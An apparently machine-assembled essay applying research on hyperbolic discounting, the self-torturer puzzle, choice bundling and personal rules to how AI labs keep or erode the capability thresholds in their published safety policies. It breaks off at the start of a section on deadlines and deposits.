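# Precommitment and Bright-Line Rules for AI Labs Facing Repeated Scaling Decisions

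## How many small scaling decisions become a self-control problem

Companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, regularly decide whether to train, use or release a model somewhat stronger than their last one. A lab is more likely to build a dangerous system through a long series of these scaling decisions than through one large choice. Each decision seems acceptable when managers compare the new model with the previous one, but together the decisions can lead to a system the lab would have refused to build in a single step.

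People face the same problem with drinking, debt and overeating, and they have found some defences. One is precommitment, an action taken now that removes a later option or makes it less attractive. Another is the bright line, a limit clear enough that anyone can tell when it has been crossed. AI labs began publishing their own limits in 2023, and research on human self-control offers some guidance on which limits are likely to hold.

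Senior managers usually make scaling decisions, answering to a board and to investors. In many large labs, they also work under a safety policy that the company wrote. METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, and the first one followed that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have published one. The early policies were tentative about outside control, and METR describes three of them as expressing an intention to explore oversight by third parties or boards.

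The gains from a scale-up arrive fairly soon and are easy to count. A stronger model brings in revenue and moves the lab up the rankings. It also speeds up work on the next model, because labs use their own models for research. The harm is delayed and uncertain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical model of two competing AI firms, represents this harm as the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The risk appears once the more advanced firm's capability passes a safety threshold, and it never falls as the gap widens. A manager who approves a scale-up sees the revenue in the next quarterly accounts, but no accounts show the added risk. If nothing goes wrong, the manager can't tell whether the decision was safe or lucky.

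Under these conditions, a limit can erode, loosening through steps that each seem small or justified. Erosion has several possible causes, which call for different remedies.

### A preference that reverses as the reward comes near

The standard economic account of waiting assumes a constant discount rate, so each extra period of delay removes the same fraction of a reward's value. Someone who discounts this way may be very impatient, but the passing of time alone never changes which of two rewards they prefer, because postponing both by a year reduces their values by the same fraction.

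Experiments on people and animals often fit a different curve. Hyperbolic discounting means valuing rewards so that a near one gains weight sharply as it approaches, which can reverse an earlier preference. The psychiatrist George Ainslie has built a theory of self-control on this pattern. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control*, gives the most common formula:

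V = A / (1 + kD)

V is the present value of the reward, A is its value if received immediately, D is the delay, and k is how steeply the reward is discounted. In this example, k = 1 and the choice is between 60 units and 100 units that arrive one period later.

| Periods until the smaller reward | Value of 60 units | Value of 100 units, one period later |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 14.3 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 |
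| 1 | 30 | 33.3 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 40 |
| 0 | 60 | 50 |

Five periods before the smaller reward arrives, the person values waiting at 14.3 and the smaller reward at 10. Waiting is still worth more to them one period ahead. The two values are equal half a period ahead, and at the moment of choice waiting is worth 50 and the smaller reward 60. The person's preference reverses even though the rewards have not changed and they have learned nothing new about them.

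Now suppose a lab gains 60 units by releasing a model in the quarter it is finished, and 100 units by releasing it a quarter later with better safeguards. More than a year ahead, the managers prefer to finish the safeguards, and they may sincerely write that preference into a policy. When the model is ready, they prefer to release it immediately. So a lab that breaks its promise was not necessarily lying when it made it, and outsiders can infer little about what a lab will do later from its sincerity at the start.

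Ainslie reviews experiments in which preferences reversed in pigeons and in people, over periods that for people ranged from days to decades. These reversals don't seem to depend on craving or excitement, since they also occur when both rewards are far off. Offered $50 after one year or $100 after three, some people chose the $50, but they often dropped that preference once both payments moved three years further away. This matters for labs because an effect that required craving or excitement would be a poor fit for a boardroom. Many economists use a simpler "quasi-hyperbolic" curve, which gives extra weight to the present and discounts steadily after that. *It will be worth it, in the end* explains that both curves predict the reversal, so the choice between them matters little here.

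The evidence is mixed. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, note that many people appear consistent over time when experimenters give them very simple decisions. Ainslie himself thinks that people can learn to discount money at a steady rate by making it a rule for themselves, and companies with finance departments have presumably learned this better than most people.

The order of gains and losses also matters. Large training runs cost a lot upfront and earn money later, so a manager who overvalued the present might approve fewer of them. Economists who apply hyperbolic discounting to ordinary companies reach similar results; *Firm Investment Decisions Under Hyperbolic Discounting*, for example, finds that the firm invests too little. The self-control account therefore fits best when the lab has already paid for training and is choosing between releasing the model now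 and spending another quarter on safeguards. An impatient lab will then underinvest in safeguards, because their benefits come later.

### Steps too small to refuse

A lab could have perfectly steady preferences and still go too far. The philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) isolated the problem in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, where he imagined a man wearing a device that passes electric current through his body. The dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week the man may leave the dial alone or move it up by one, but he may never move it back. He earns $10,000 for each advance.

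*The puzzle of the self-torturer* describes a man who cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings on a dial, so at each one he has an apparently good reason to take money to move up to the next. He can feel the difference between distant settings, because each week he may try the whole range before the dial returns to its place. He can therefore foresee settings so painful that he would gladly give up his fortune to return to 0. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. Philosophers call such circular preferences intransitive.

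The man prefers setting 301 to setting 300 on the day, and he would have said the same a year earlier, so the trap doesn't depend on when he is asked. He dislikes the combined effect of all the increases, but he never faces that effect in a single decision. A lab that judges each model only against its predecessor is in a similar position. If each scale-up adds less risk than the lab's tests can detect, each new model will compare favourably with the last.

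The dial analogy is imperfect because a lab can partly reverse a scale-up by withdrawing the model from its own service, although it cannot recall a model whose weights (the numbers that encode what it learned) anyone can already download. Some scale-ups also bring a clear jump in ability, which is easier to notice and refuse than a tiny step.

Quinn's remedy was to choose a reasonable stopping point at the outset and keep to it. Unlike the weekly comparison, a plan gives the man a reason to stop at one particular setting, because he decided in advance to stop there. When he reaches it, the next setting will still look better, so he may wonder why he should keep to the plan. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, quotes Quinn's answer that a reasonable strategy "still binds" if it correctly anticipated all the facts, including facts about preferences. New information can justify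 a new plan, but a renewed wish for another $10,000 doesn't count, because the man knew from the start that he would have it.

That condition is harder for a lab to apply than for the self-torturer, whose device never surprises him. Every new AI model brings new information about abilities, safeguards and competitors, so a lab that wants to move its stopping point can nearly always cite something it did not know when it chose that point. Sometimes the new information justifies the change.

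White agrees that making a plan is good practical advice but denies that it solves the puzzle. Suppose the man makes no plan, trusts himself to stop in time, and ends up at 1,000. He has clearly gone wrong, even though he hasn't abandoned any intention. White thinks we should judge his choices by the plans it would have been reasonable for him to adopt, whether or not he adopted any. Applied to AI, this would mean that a lab with no written limit is open to the same criticism as one that wrote a limit and ignored it.

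Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that the man needs a plan at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), they hold that some goals are vague, and that a person can fail at them without any single action causing the failure. If someone takes a break from an important memo to browse the web, one more second of browsing won't make them miss the deadline. They have to stop at some acceptable point, but there is no fact about which one. The same is true of many safety limits, which makes them hard to defend. If a lab has promised to stop at 300, nobody can prove that 301 is dangerous. The best defence of 300 is that the lab has already chosen it, and that the argument for 301 will work just as well for 302.

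*Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence* (Budolfson, 2024) sets out why defenders of standard choice theory deny that a rational person would prefer every next step. Each further $10,000 is worth less as the man gets richer, while each further step adds pain. At some setting, the next payment must be worth less than the added pain, even if he cannot feel the difference. A rational person would not prefer that step, so rational preferences would not form the circle. Economists reason in the same way when they look for the level of pollution beyond which one more unit does more harm than good.

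Suppose each step lowers the man's wellbeing by one unit, and the nth payment raises it by 100/n units. He gains until step 100, where he is about 419 units ahead. Step 101 makes him worse off by a hundredth of a unit, which he will hardly notice. If he goes on to step 1,000, he ends about 251 units below where he began. The critics are right that this example has a first bad step, but he could take it without knowing.

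Budolfson argues that nobody at setting 0 knows what it is like to live with the pain or the money, so nobody can choose a wise stopping point, which counts against fixed plans. He advises advancing until one can tell that one has passed the best point, and then stopping. This is sensible if an overshoot is noticeable and does little harm, as in his example of a daily game in which going on pays $10,000 while the player is below a hidden number and costs $100 on the first day past it. A lab's overshoot may give no such signal, since a higher chance of disaster causes no pain until the disaster happens, and the loss may be far larger than everything the lab has gained. The case for fixing a limit in advance is therefore strongest for harms that come suddenly and cannot be undone. Budolfson's approach is better suited to harms that build up slowly in public view, such as a rising number of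 minor frauds.

### Telling three causes apart

A lab can exceed a limit it meant to keep because its managers' preferences reverse, because each step seems negligible, or because of pressure from rivals. The results look much the same from outside, but the managers want different things. Managers whose preferences reverse want to stop while the stopping date is far off, but no longer want to when it arrives. Managers who see each step as negligible favour one more step whether the decision is near or far off, and object only to the total. Managers under pressure from rivals would stop today if their rivals stopped too.

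Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts saw no credible way for a single company to slow down alone, because it could lose ground to less cautious competitors. But competition does not rule out every pause. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two equally capable firms both pause while they are not too far above the safety threshold, and both race once they are well beyond it. If that is roughly right, early erosion does lasting damage, because it moves the firms out of the range where they would have paused.

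The three causes need different remedies. If a lab's preferences reverse over time, it can bind itself early, while it still prefers to wait. If each step seems negligible, the lab can limit total scaling, so that it compares each new model with a fixed standard instead of last year's model. Neither measure is enough when rivals gain whenever the lab holds back, so several labs also need to share limits that they can check.

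In practice, these causes often occur together. A manager who wants the revenue has a reason to cite competition, because it is a more respectable motive, and it may also be a real one. When a lab loosens a rule and says that others would have gone ahead anyway, an outsider can test the claim only by seeing what the lab does when its rivals offer to stop.

### Whether a company is one self

The argument so far treats the lab as a single agent with preferences, but a company is a changing group of managers, investors and staff. The people who promise to stop at some level of ability may have left by the time a model reaches it, and their successors may never have liked the promise. If the successors break it, that could be one group overruling another rather than a failure of self-control.

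A group can reverse its plans even when no member changes their mind, which is one reason many small scaling decisions become a self-control problem. Jackson and Yariv give an example with two people, Constantine and Patience, who choose the option with the highest total value to them both. Each day of delay cuts a reward's value by half for Constantine and by 20% for Patience. If they can have 10 units today or 15 tomorrow, the 10 units are worth 10 to each of them, for a total of 20. The 15 units are worth 7.5 to Constantine and 12 to Patience, for a total of 19.5, so the pair takes the 10 units now. If both rewards come a day later, the totals are 13 for the smaller reward and 13.35 for the larger, so the pair plans to wait. When the day comes, they will reverse that plan, even though Constantine wanted the earlier reward all along and Patience wanted the later one.

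Jackson and Yariv prove this more generally. If members discount the future at different rates, any way of combining their preferences that respects unanimous wishes and gives nobody sole control must be inconsistent over time. They also ran an experiment in which people chose on behalf of others who differed in patience. Three quarters of the choosers were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time.

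Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that the theorem also assumes that the group weighs its options in the same way at every date. Without this assumption, a group can keep to its plans if its members' influence shifts over time in the right proportions. In the example, Patience's share of the influence would have to rise from a half to about 62% after one day. The pair would then value the early reward at 10 and the later one at about 10.3, and would wait as planned. In a lab, the more patient members would have to gain influence over the years. Influence in companies does shift, but it follows funding rounds, resignations and appointments, and there is no reason to expect these to favour the patient members.

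Experiments on real groups have had mixed results. *Fickle groups* (Chaudhry and Hussain, 2024) reports an experiment in which 425 female community health workers in Pakistan divided up tasks over three weeks, alone and in randomly formed groups. The groups leaned more towards the present than the individuals did, and the most present-minded member had the largest effect on the result. But laboratory groups that deliberated and then voted by majority have made patient and consistent choices, so the decision procedure may matter a good deal. None of these groups had the chief executive, shareholders or written policy that an AI lab may have.

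Investors can produce the same effect from outside. Caramp, Kozlowski and Teeple (2024) model a firm whose shares are hard to trade and find that it acts as if it discounted quasi-hyperbolically. When the shares become harder to trade, the firm invests less if it cannot bind itself, but its investment changes little if it can. *Firm Investment Decisions Under Hyperbolic Discounting* likewise shows that conflicts of interest inside a company can look like short-sightedness.

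So a company can behave like a person with weak self-control even if nobody in it is weak-willed. Part of the comparison holds, but the remedy is different. A person who keeps breaking resolutions has to deal with their own future wishes, while a lab has to deal with whoever will hold power later, so who may rewrite the rule matters more than how firmly today's managers believe in it.

Nobody appears to have measured how an AI lab discounts delayed gains and harms, or whether its preferences reverse as a release approaches, so applying this research to labs is an analogy. It can suggest where a rule is likely to fail, but it cannot show that impatience caused a particular lab's decision, because rivalry, new evidence or a change of management may explain the decision equally well.

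### The kinds of rule a lab can adopt

Precommitment works by changing the later choice itself. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him when he asks for release. *Humanity needs a Ulysses Pact for AI* compares AI's promised breakthroughs to the Sirens' song. Most precommitments are milder and discourage an option without removing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a worker who joins a retirement scheme that deducts part of her pay, charges a penalty for withdrawals and requires a month's notice before she can leave. The notice period helps because it separates the decision to leave from the moment of temptation. Pigeons can precommit too, as in an experiment Ainslie describes where they pecked a key whose only effect was to spare them a later choice between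 a little food at once and more food after a delay.

A personal rule is one that an agent sets for itself and must follow while temptation is present, with no outside enforcer. Ainslie attributes the rule's strength to the agent's expectations about its own future behavior. A recovering alcoholic refuses one drink because accepting it would damage her belief that she will stay sober, and without that belief she has little reason to refuse the next one. The rule holds as long as she bundles her choices, meaning that she treats the present choice as deciding a whole series of similar ones.

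A personal rule of this kind needs a bright line. Drinkers have one between some alcohol and none, but dieters have to eat, and no clear line separates a moderate meal from an excessive one. Ainslie cites studies in which about half of alcoholics quit for good, while 5% of overweight dieters kept their weight down long term. The comparison is suggestive at best, since hunger and addiction differ in many other ways. AI labs are in a position closer to the dieter's, because a company that exists to build AI models cannot easily adopt a rule of abstinence and so has to draw a line somewhere on a continuous scale.

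Labs draw the line with a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which a lab's policy requires stronger safeguards or a stop. The threshold is usually part of an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model has ability X, safeguard Y will be in place before work continues. A lab might promise that if a model can give a beginner serious help with making a biological weapon, it will protect the model against theft before going further. Such a promise has two of the features that research on self-control in people recommends. The lab makes it before the temptation arrives, and measures the model against a fixed level of danger. But as long as the lab can rewrite the policy whenever it likes, the promise remains a personal rule, even if the document looks formal.

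Published safety frameworks were weak on the most important commitment, which is to pause development when safeguards fall short. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers on whether they had such a policy. None scored above 50%, and eight scored 25% or less.

### Four questions for every rule

The research on people and groups suggests four questions to put to any limit that a lab adopts.

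1. Can people tell when the lab has crossed it? In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Meta's commitment to stop applies to models that "uniquely enable" a threat. A competitor's release could therefore loosen the limit without any decision by Meta, because a second model with the same ability is no longer unique. The policy of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, speaks of risks that are "material and unjustifiable", and two honest readers could disagree about both words. Numbers do not always settle the matter. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares six rules for slowing a leading lab, one of which reserves minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research. Outsiders could check that rule only if they knew how the lab classifies its computing, and a lab that wanted more capability research might relabel some of it as safety work.

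2. Who can change it? If the managers who want the next model can also rewrite the limit, the limit binds them only as long as they agree with it. Giving the power to a board, a regulator or a group of labs removes that weakness and brings another, because somebody must fix the rule before the facts are in. The regulator in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* has to commit before knowing how productive safety research will be, and may turn out to have been too strict or too lax. METR notes that labs may update their policies as they come to understand the risks better. That is a good reason to allow changes, and it is also the reason a lab would give if it simply wanted to go ahead.

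3. What does breaking or changing it cost? The worker in the retirement scheme pays a penalty and waits a month. A lab might lose money, customers, staff or legal permission to operate, or it might lose nothing but some public trust. The cost has to be large beside the gain from one scale-up, which for a leading lab can be very large indeed. Breaking a rule and changing it may also carry different prices. If a violation brings a scandal while a quiet amendment brings none, a sensible manager will amend.

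4. Does giving way once make the next time likelier? Ainslie describes an alcoholic who reasons that a drink on New Year's Eve would not endanger the rest of the year. The same may then be true of her birthday, then of a friend's birthday, and then of Saturdays. A lab that relaxes a safeguard for one model because the added risk is small, or because a rival is close behind, has accepted an argument that will probably be available for the next model too. An exception does less damage if it depends on a condition that seldom occurs and that the lab cannot bring about itself.

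## Experiments on treating one choice as a test of many

In Ainslie's example, a recovering alcoholic refuses one drink to protect her belief that she will stay sober. *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining* (Ainslie and Monterosso, 2003) compares her successive selves to players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating once but does badly if everyone cheats. Her later selves cannot punish her for drinking today, but the prospect that they will drink too works much like a threat of punishment.

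The account depends on two claims: that adding up a series of future rewards favours patience, and that people treat their present choice as evidence of how they will choose later. Experiments have supported the first claim fairly well, but experimenters have found the second much harder to test.

### How adding up rewards favours waiting

Suppose an agent with hyperbolic discounting and k = 1 faces the earlier choice between 60 units now and 100 units one period later, and that a similar choice recurs every three periods. The agent compares the present value of always taking the smaller reward with the present value of always waiting.

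| Choices in the series | Always taking 60 | Always waiting for 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 |
| 2 | 75 | 70 |
| 3 | 83.6 | 82.5 |
| 4 | 89.6 | 91.6 |

The immediate choice favours the smaller reward by 10 units. The next choice is three periods away, so the agent now values its 60 units at 15 and its 100 units at 20, which favours waiting by 5. The two choices after that favour waiting by 3.9 and 3.1 units. Over all four choices, waiting is worth about 2 units more.

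An agent who discounted at a constant rate would never switch. If each period of delay halved a reward's value, the 100 units would be worth 50 at the moment of choice, so this agent would also take the 60. For a choice three periods away, both values would be an eighth as large, 7.5 for the smaller reward and 6.25 for the larger, so their ratio would be the same. Over four choices, the smaller rewards would total 68.6 and the larger ones 57.1. Bundling wouldn't change this agent's choice, and the agent doesn't need it because its preferences never reverse.

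However, the hyperbolic agent could take the 60 now and wait on every later occasion. Over four choices that plan is worth 101.6, which is more than always waiting. Adding up the values of the choices is therefore not enough to produce self-control. An agent that is sure it will be patient next time has every reason to take the 60 now, and it will wait only if it believes that taking the 60 would make it less patient later.

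That belief has to be strong. In a series of four choices, giving way gains the agent 10 units now but risks 12 units, which is how much more it would get from being patient than from being impatient on the three later occasions. The agent will wait only if it believes that giving way would cut its chance of later patience by more than 83 percentage points. In a series of ten, giving way risks 22.9 units, so a cut of 44 points is enough.

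### When few choices remain

If the series has only three choices, including the present one, patience in the later choices is worth only 8.9 units more than impatience. The agent gains 10 units by giving in now, so it will take the 60 whatever it believes about its later choices. A personal rule therefore weakens as the agent expects fewer further choices.

Ainslie and Monterosso make a related point by imagining an angel who reveals the future to a smoker trying to quit. If the angel says she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, refusing today's cigarette seems pointless. If the angel says she will never smoke again after today, the cigarette seems harmless. She has no reason to refuse in either case, because nothing she does today can change what she does later.

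A foreseeable last choice does even more damage. An agent that knows it will give in at the last choice cannot protect that choice by holding out at the one before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier choice. The economists Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, avoid this conclusion by assuming that people are unsure how strong their own will is. In their model, an early choice teaches people about their willpower, which affects what they attempt later. In the final period, the weak-willed always give in because they have no later choices to protect.

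Nobody has tested this on an AI lab, but the results suggest that a lab's rule could fail just when its models are most capable. If managers think one company will have an unbeatable lead within two or three models, they expect few further decisions in which a record of restraint could help them, so they have little reason to follow their own rule. This depends on what the managers believe, not on how many decisions actually remain, and managers who want to release a model have a motive to believe that the race is nearly over. A lab that is certain it will eventually drop its limits also has little reason to keep them now, like the smoker who hears that she will be back to a pack a day tomorrow.

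Two things could offset this. A single scale-up may be dangerous enough for the managers to refuse it without considering it as part of a series. They may also expect to answer to courts, governments or the public after the race, which would extend the series beyond it. But a rule that has to hold through the end of the race should not depend only on the lab's wish to keep its promises to itself.

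### What happened when experimenters bundled choices

Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello (2001) ran the best-known experiment on people, which Bénabou and Tirole describe. They first used computerised auctions to find two sums of money for each student, such that the student preferred the smaller sum today to the larger one in six days, but preferred the larger one when both were delayed by another ten days. The experimenters then offered the immediate choice again and explained that students would face it again after 10, 20, 30 and 40 days, and would be free to choose differently each time. After this explanation, 33% of the students switched to the larger sum.

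Other students were told in addition that their present choice was the best indication of what they would choose every time, and 46% of them switched. Another group made one binding choice for all five occasions, and 84% switched.

The 84% supports the arithmetic but is weak evidence about willpower, because students who had settled all five choices could not give way later and had no need to predict themselves. The effect was much smaller in the conditions that left students free, which are closer to real life. With so few participants, the gap between 33% and 46% may have been chance. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, note that the suggestion did make a significant difference when the students were choosing food. Schuhr, in the economics doctoral thesis *Regulation of Choice Behavior*, objects to the wording of the suggestion, which presented an unproven and probably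 untrue claim as fact.

Hofmeyr, Ainslie and two colleagues (2011) used the same three conditions with cigarette smokers. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a 2019 systematic review, reports that in both studies people discounted delayed rewards less steeply when they heard the suggestion, and less steeply still when they had to choose for the whole series. According to Stein and Madden, the suggestion alone made the smokers significantly more willing to wait for money. The review found only four experiments on bundling, three with positive results and one without.

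Bundling also affects animals' choices. In *Building blocks of self-control*, Ainslie and Monterosso (2003) gave rats two levers, one that released sugar water immediately and one that released it after three seconds. They measured how much immediate sugar water a rat valued as highly as a fixed delayed amount. In the bundled condition, each press delivered the chosen reward three times in a row. All eight rats tolerated delay better in this condition. Rats presumably don't reason about their own character, so the result suggests that the benefit of bundling comes from the shape of the discount curve and does not depend on culture.

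Most of these experiments did not hold the total reward constant. Three rewards are worth more than one, and people discount large sums less steeply than small ones, so the larger total might have made participants more patient. Stein and Madden kept the total the same by offering 252 adults online a hypothetical $500 now or $1,000 later, paid in one, three or nine instalments. For a single payment, participants would accept an average delay of about 266 days. With three instalments, they would accept a delay of 443 days between each smaller payment and the corresponding larger one, and with nine instalments, 715 days. These averages were close to what the hyperbolic sums predict, although individuals varied a good deal.

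The dangers of a scale-up are delayed losses, but most of the research concerns delayed gains. One exception is *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* (2022), a study of 302 smokers. Bundling increased the weight the smokers gave to future losses more than the weight they gave to future gains. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes labs will add up small risks.

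Schuhr's own experiment paid 266 students real money, and its results are harder to interpret. Schuhr estimated what share of choices fitted steady, exponential discounting rather than the impulsive hyperbolic kind. Presenting choices as a series raised that share by 31 percentage points. But when the first choice bound the student for the rest of the series, the share fell by 33 points, which cancelled the gain. Schuhr treats the overall result as strong support for bundling, but the fall fits the theory poorly, because bundling should work best when the series is guaranteed, as it did for Kirby and Guastello. The share also rose only for the first choice in each series. This might be because bundling weakens as a series runs out, as the theory predicts, but the experiment was not designed to show that.

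Khan and Dhar (2007) pose a more serious challenge. In *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, they found that thinking about later choices can make people less restrained. They offered 80 students a free rental of either a highbrow film or an entertaining but forgettable one. Of the students who expected to choose once, 57.5% took a forgettable film, compared with 80% of those who knew they would choose again the following week.

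Khan and Dhar attribute this to optimism. People expect to choose the worthy film next time, so they feel less guilty about choosing the other one now. In a separate experiment, people overestimated how virtuously they would behave later. The students in effect followed the plan worth 101.6 in the example, taking the tempting reward now and planning to be patient later. Khan and Dhar accept that adding up can encourage restraint when people see the present choice as a sign of later ones, as they may with an addiction. Otherwise, a long series of future choices gives them more opportunities to postpone good behaviour.

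A lab could make the same mistake by releasing a model with weak safeguards while promising stronger ones for its successor. Managers may sincerely expect to keep the promise, which makes the current release easier to approve. Reminding them that many scaling decisions lie ahead could therefore backfire, unless they also have some reason to think this decision will shape the later ones.

Nobody has isolated that belief in an experiment. Ainslie (2009), in *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure*, concedes that the idea that people treat a present choice as a test case "does not lend itself to experimental test". He relies on thought experiments like the angel, and on the common experience of dieters for whom one chocolate matters far more than the weight it adds. This is reasonable support for a hypothesis about individuals, but weak evidence for predicting what a company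 will do.

### How one lapse can bring collapse

Bénabou and Tirole think Ainslie does not clearly explain why misbehaving today should make misbehaviour tomorrow more likely, and they propose a reason. In their model, people learn how strong their will is only when they are tempted, and afterwards they cannot recall how the temptation felt. But they remember what they did, so they judge their will by their past actions.

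The model covers two periods. In each one, a person decides whether to attempt restraint at all. If she does, she meets the temptation and either holds out or gives in. In the simplest version, strong-willed people always hold out. A weak-willed person may hold out in the first period if

c/β − (B − b) ≤ δλL

On the left side, c is the discomfort of resisting and β is strength of will, a number below one. Dividing c by β gives the discomfort more weight when her will is weak. B is the benefit of holding out, and b is the smaller benefit of trying and then giving in, so the left side is the net pain of resisting as she feels it at the time. On the right side, L is what she would lose in the second period by no longer trusting herself, λ is the chance that she will remember a lapse, and δ is an ordinary discount for delay.

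Suppose that she will attempt restraint as long as she thinks there is at least a 50% chance that her will is strong, and that she starts at 60%. Only weak-willed people give in, so one remembered lapse lowers her estimate to zero, and she doesn't try in the next period. She may be worse off even if her will is weak, since smoking less for a morning is better than not cutting down at all.

Clinicians call this pattern the abstinence violation effect. Ainslie and Monterosso describe a smoker who abstains for weeks, gives in once, and then no longer believes in her abstinence enough to resist the next cigarette. To save her remaining confidence, she may decide that her rule never covered certain situations. People come to believe in the same way that they cannot speak in public, or cannot stop eating doughnuts once they start. Making an exception protects the rest of the rule, but people stop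 trying in the situations they have exempted.

A company's staff can lose confidence in its policy. If engineers see the company waive a safety requirement to meet a launch date, they may stop preparing the safeguards for the next model, because they no longer expect the company to wait for them. The safeguards will then be late, and waiting for them will mean a longer delay. A lab might also make an exception like the doughnut one, by deciding that its limits do not apply when a rival is close behind.

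Memory matters in the formula because a lapse that nobody remembers does not damage confidence. Bénabou and Tirole think this is why some households keep money for rent and food in separate envelopes. The envelopes do not stop anyone from spending the rent money, but they make doing so hard to overlook. When employees leave a company, they take their knowledge of past lapses with them. A public log of every exception to a safety policy would make later managers and outsiders more likely to know what happened, and managers may prefer not to keep one for the same reason.

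Bénabou and Tirole also show that a person learns nothing about her own willpower when she is forced to show restraint. Someone whose parents always made her behave may have too little confidence to attempt restraint once she is free. Similarly, a lab that held back only because it lacked computing power has given little evidence of what it will do when it has enough.

### Why "this case is different" defeats a vague rule

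An excuse lets the agent choose the plan worth 101.6. If the present case is unlike the later ones, giving in now is no evidence of how the agent will act in them, so it can take its 60 units and still expect to be patient later. A vague rule makes such excuses easy to find because it doesn't specify which cases are alike.

Bénabou and Tirole acknowledge that some excuses are good, such as when a daily jogger stays home in extreme weather or a guest breaks a diet because the host has prepared a special dessert. Their model includes such cases by letting the discomfort of resisting vary, so that even a strong-willed person would sensibly give in when it is high. Four patterns of behaviour can result.

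| Rule | Strong-willed person | Weak-willed person |
|---|---|---|
| Impulsive | Holds out in ordinary cases, gives in to hard ones | Always gives in |
| Flexible | Holds out in ordinary cases, gives in to hard ones | Holds out in ordinary cases, gives in to hard ones |
| Bright line | Always holds out | Holds out in ordinary cases, gives in to hard ones |
| Compulsive | Always holds out | Always gives in |

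The flexible rule is often the best of these, if people can sustain it. A person can if she is confident enough and can tell afterwards whether a case really was hard. When nobody can tell, the rule undermines itself. If people gave in only to hard cases, giving in would be no sign of weakness. A weak-willed person would then have no reason to hold out, because she could give in to an ordinary case, call it hard, and keep her good opinion of herself.

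Suppose someone is 80% sure that her will is strong, believes that 30% of cases are hard, and knows that weak-willed people always give in. After a lapse that she cannot classify as hard or easy, she should be about 55% sure that her will is strong. If she needs only 50% to keep trying, her confidence will survive a first lapse for which she has a plausible excuse. By keeping her confidence above that threshold, the excuse removes the penalty that would have deterred her from giving in.

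A bright-line rule makes it harder to excuse a lapse because it allows no exceptions. Anyone who crosses the line counts as weak, so even weak-willed people have a reason to hold out in ordinary cases. The drawback is that strong-willed people must also hold out in hard cases, when giving in would be sensible.

This suggests that a lab may be able to sustain a flexible rule if its escape clause depends on a fact that outsiders can check, such as whether a rival has released a comparable model. When the clause depends instead on the lab's own judgement that a danger is small or a test was flawed, the people who want the release also decide whether the excuse is good. Even outside checking is not enough if the excuse is nearly always available, as pressure from rivals may be.

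### When rules become too rigid

People can also keep following a rule long after it has stopped serving them. Bénabou and Tirole describe compulsive people, such as misers, workaholics and people with anorexia, who are so afraid of discovering that they are weak that they treat every decision as a test of will, even when little is at stake. In their model, this is more likely when a person's confidence is low and excuses are hard to check. The conditions that make a bright line useful therefore also make it likely to do harm.

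Ainslie and Monterosso point out that personal rules work best on things people can count. A miser can track every coin but has no comparable measure of friendship, so he puts his rule about money first. They also describe a financier who damages the business by insisting on the highest profit every year. In an AI lab, a limit on a test score may draw attention away from dangers that no test measures, and staff may come to regard a model that stays just under the limit as safe.

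Rules also give people a motive not to notice their own lapses. Ainslie and Monterosso compare the rule-keeper to a country that has threatened war under certain conditions, which then arise. The country wants neither to fight nor to lose its credibility, so it looks for a way not to notice them. A lab that has promised to stop when a model shows a certain ability can similarly avoid both stopping and breaking its promise by testing late or in a way that is unlikely to reveal the ability. A strict rule therefore needs testers who gain nothing from finding that the ability is absent.

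Very strict rules can cause the lapses they are meant to prevent. Ainslie and Monterosso suggest that some people binge because their rules otherwise leave them so little pleasure that an occasional escape serves even their long-term interests. A lab that forbade itself every scale-up would come under similar pressure, and breaking that rule would make its narrower, more important limits look less credible. It would do better to adopt fewer prohibitions and keep them.

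### Other explanations of self-control

Some psychologists think that willpower works like a muscle, which tires with use and grows stronger with practice. Ainslie and Monterosso object that tiredness should weaken self-control in every situation, whereas many people fail regularly in one situation and manage well in others. Later replications of the tiredness experiments have found small effects or none. If the muscle theory were right, a lab would be most at risk when it faced difficult decisions in quick succession, and spacing them out would help.

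Another explanation is that people resist temptation by keeping their minds off it. Children waiting for a treat hold out longer when they look away from it, and the philosopher Richard Holton argues that resolutions work because people decline to reopen the question, which requires no prediction about later choices. Ainslie accepts that this helps for a while but doubts that anyone can avoid reconsidering for years. A company is even less able to avoid the question, because its investors and competitors keep raising it. It can still limit how often it reconsiders, for instance by allowing changes to a safety policy only on fixed dates and never while a model is awaiting release.

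Habit may explain some of what looks like willpower. People who always exercise before breakfast do not seem to struggle with the decision each morning. Ainslie replies that such a habit depends less on the number of repetitions than on the absence of unexcused lapses. Missing a run because of a storm does little harm, while missing one out of reluctance makes the next morning harder. If he is right, a lab cannot rely on a safety check just because its staff have carried it out many times. On most of those occasions, the check may have delayed nothing and nobody may have had a reason to skip it.

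## Experiments on deadlines, locked savings and deposits

A personal rule lasts only as long as the agent expects to keep it. Odysseus did not have to rely on his own resolve, because his crew had tied him to the mast. The rope would have been little use if the sailors had also heard the song that made him want to be untied, but they had wax in their ears.

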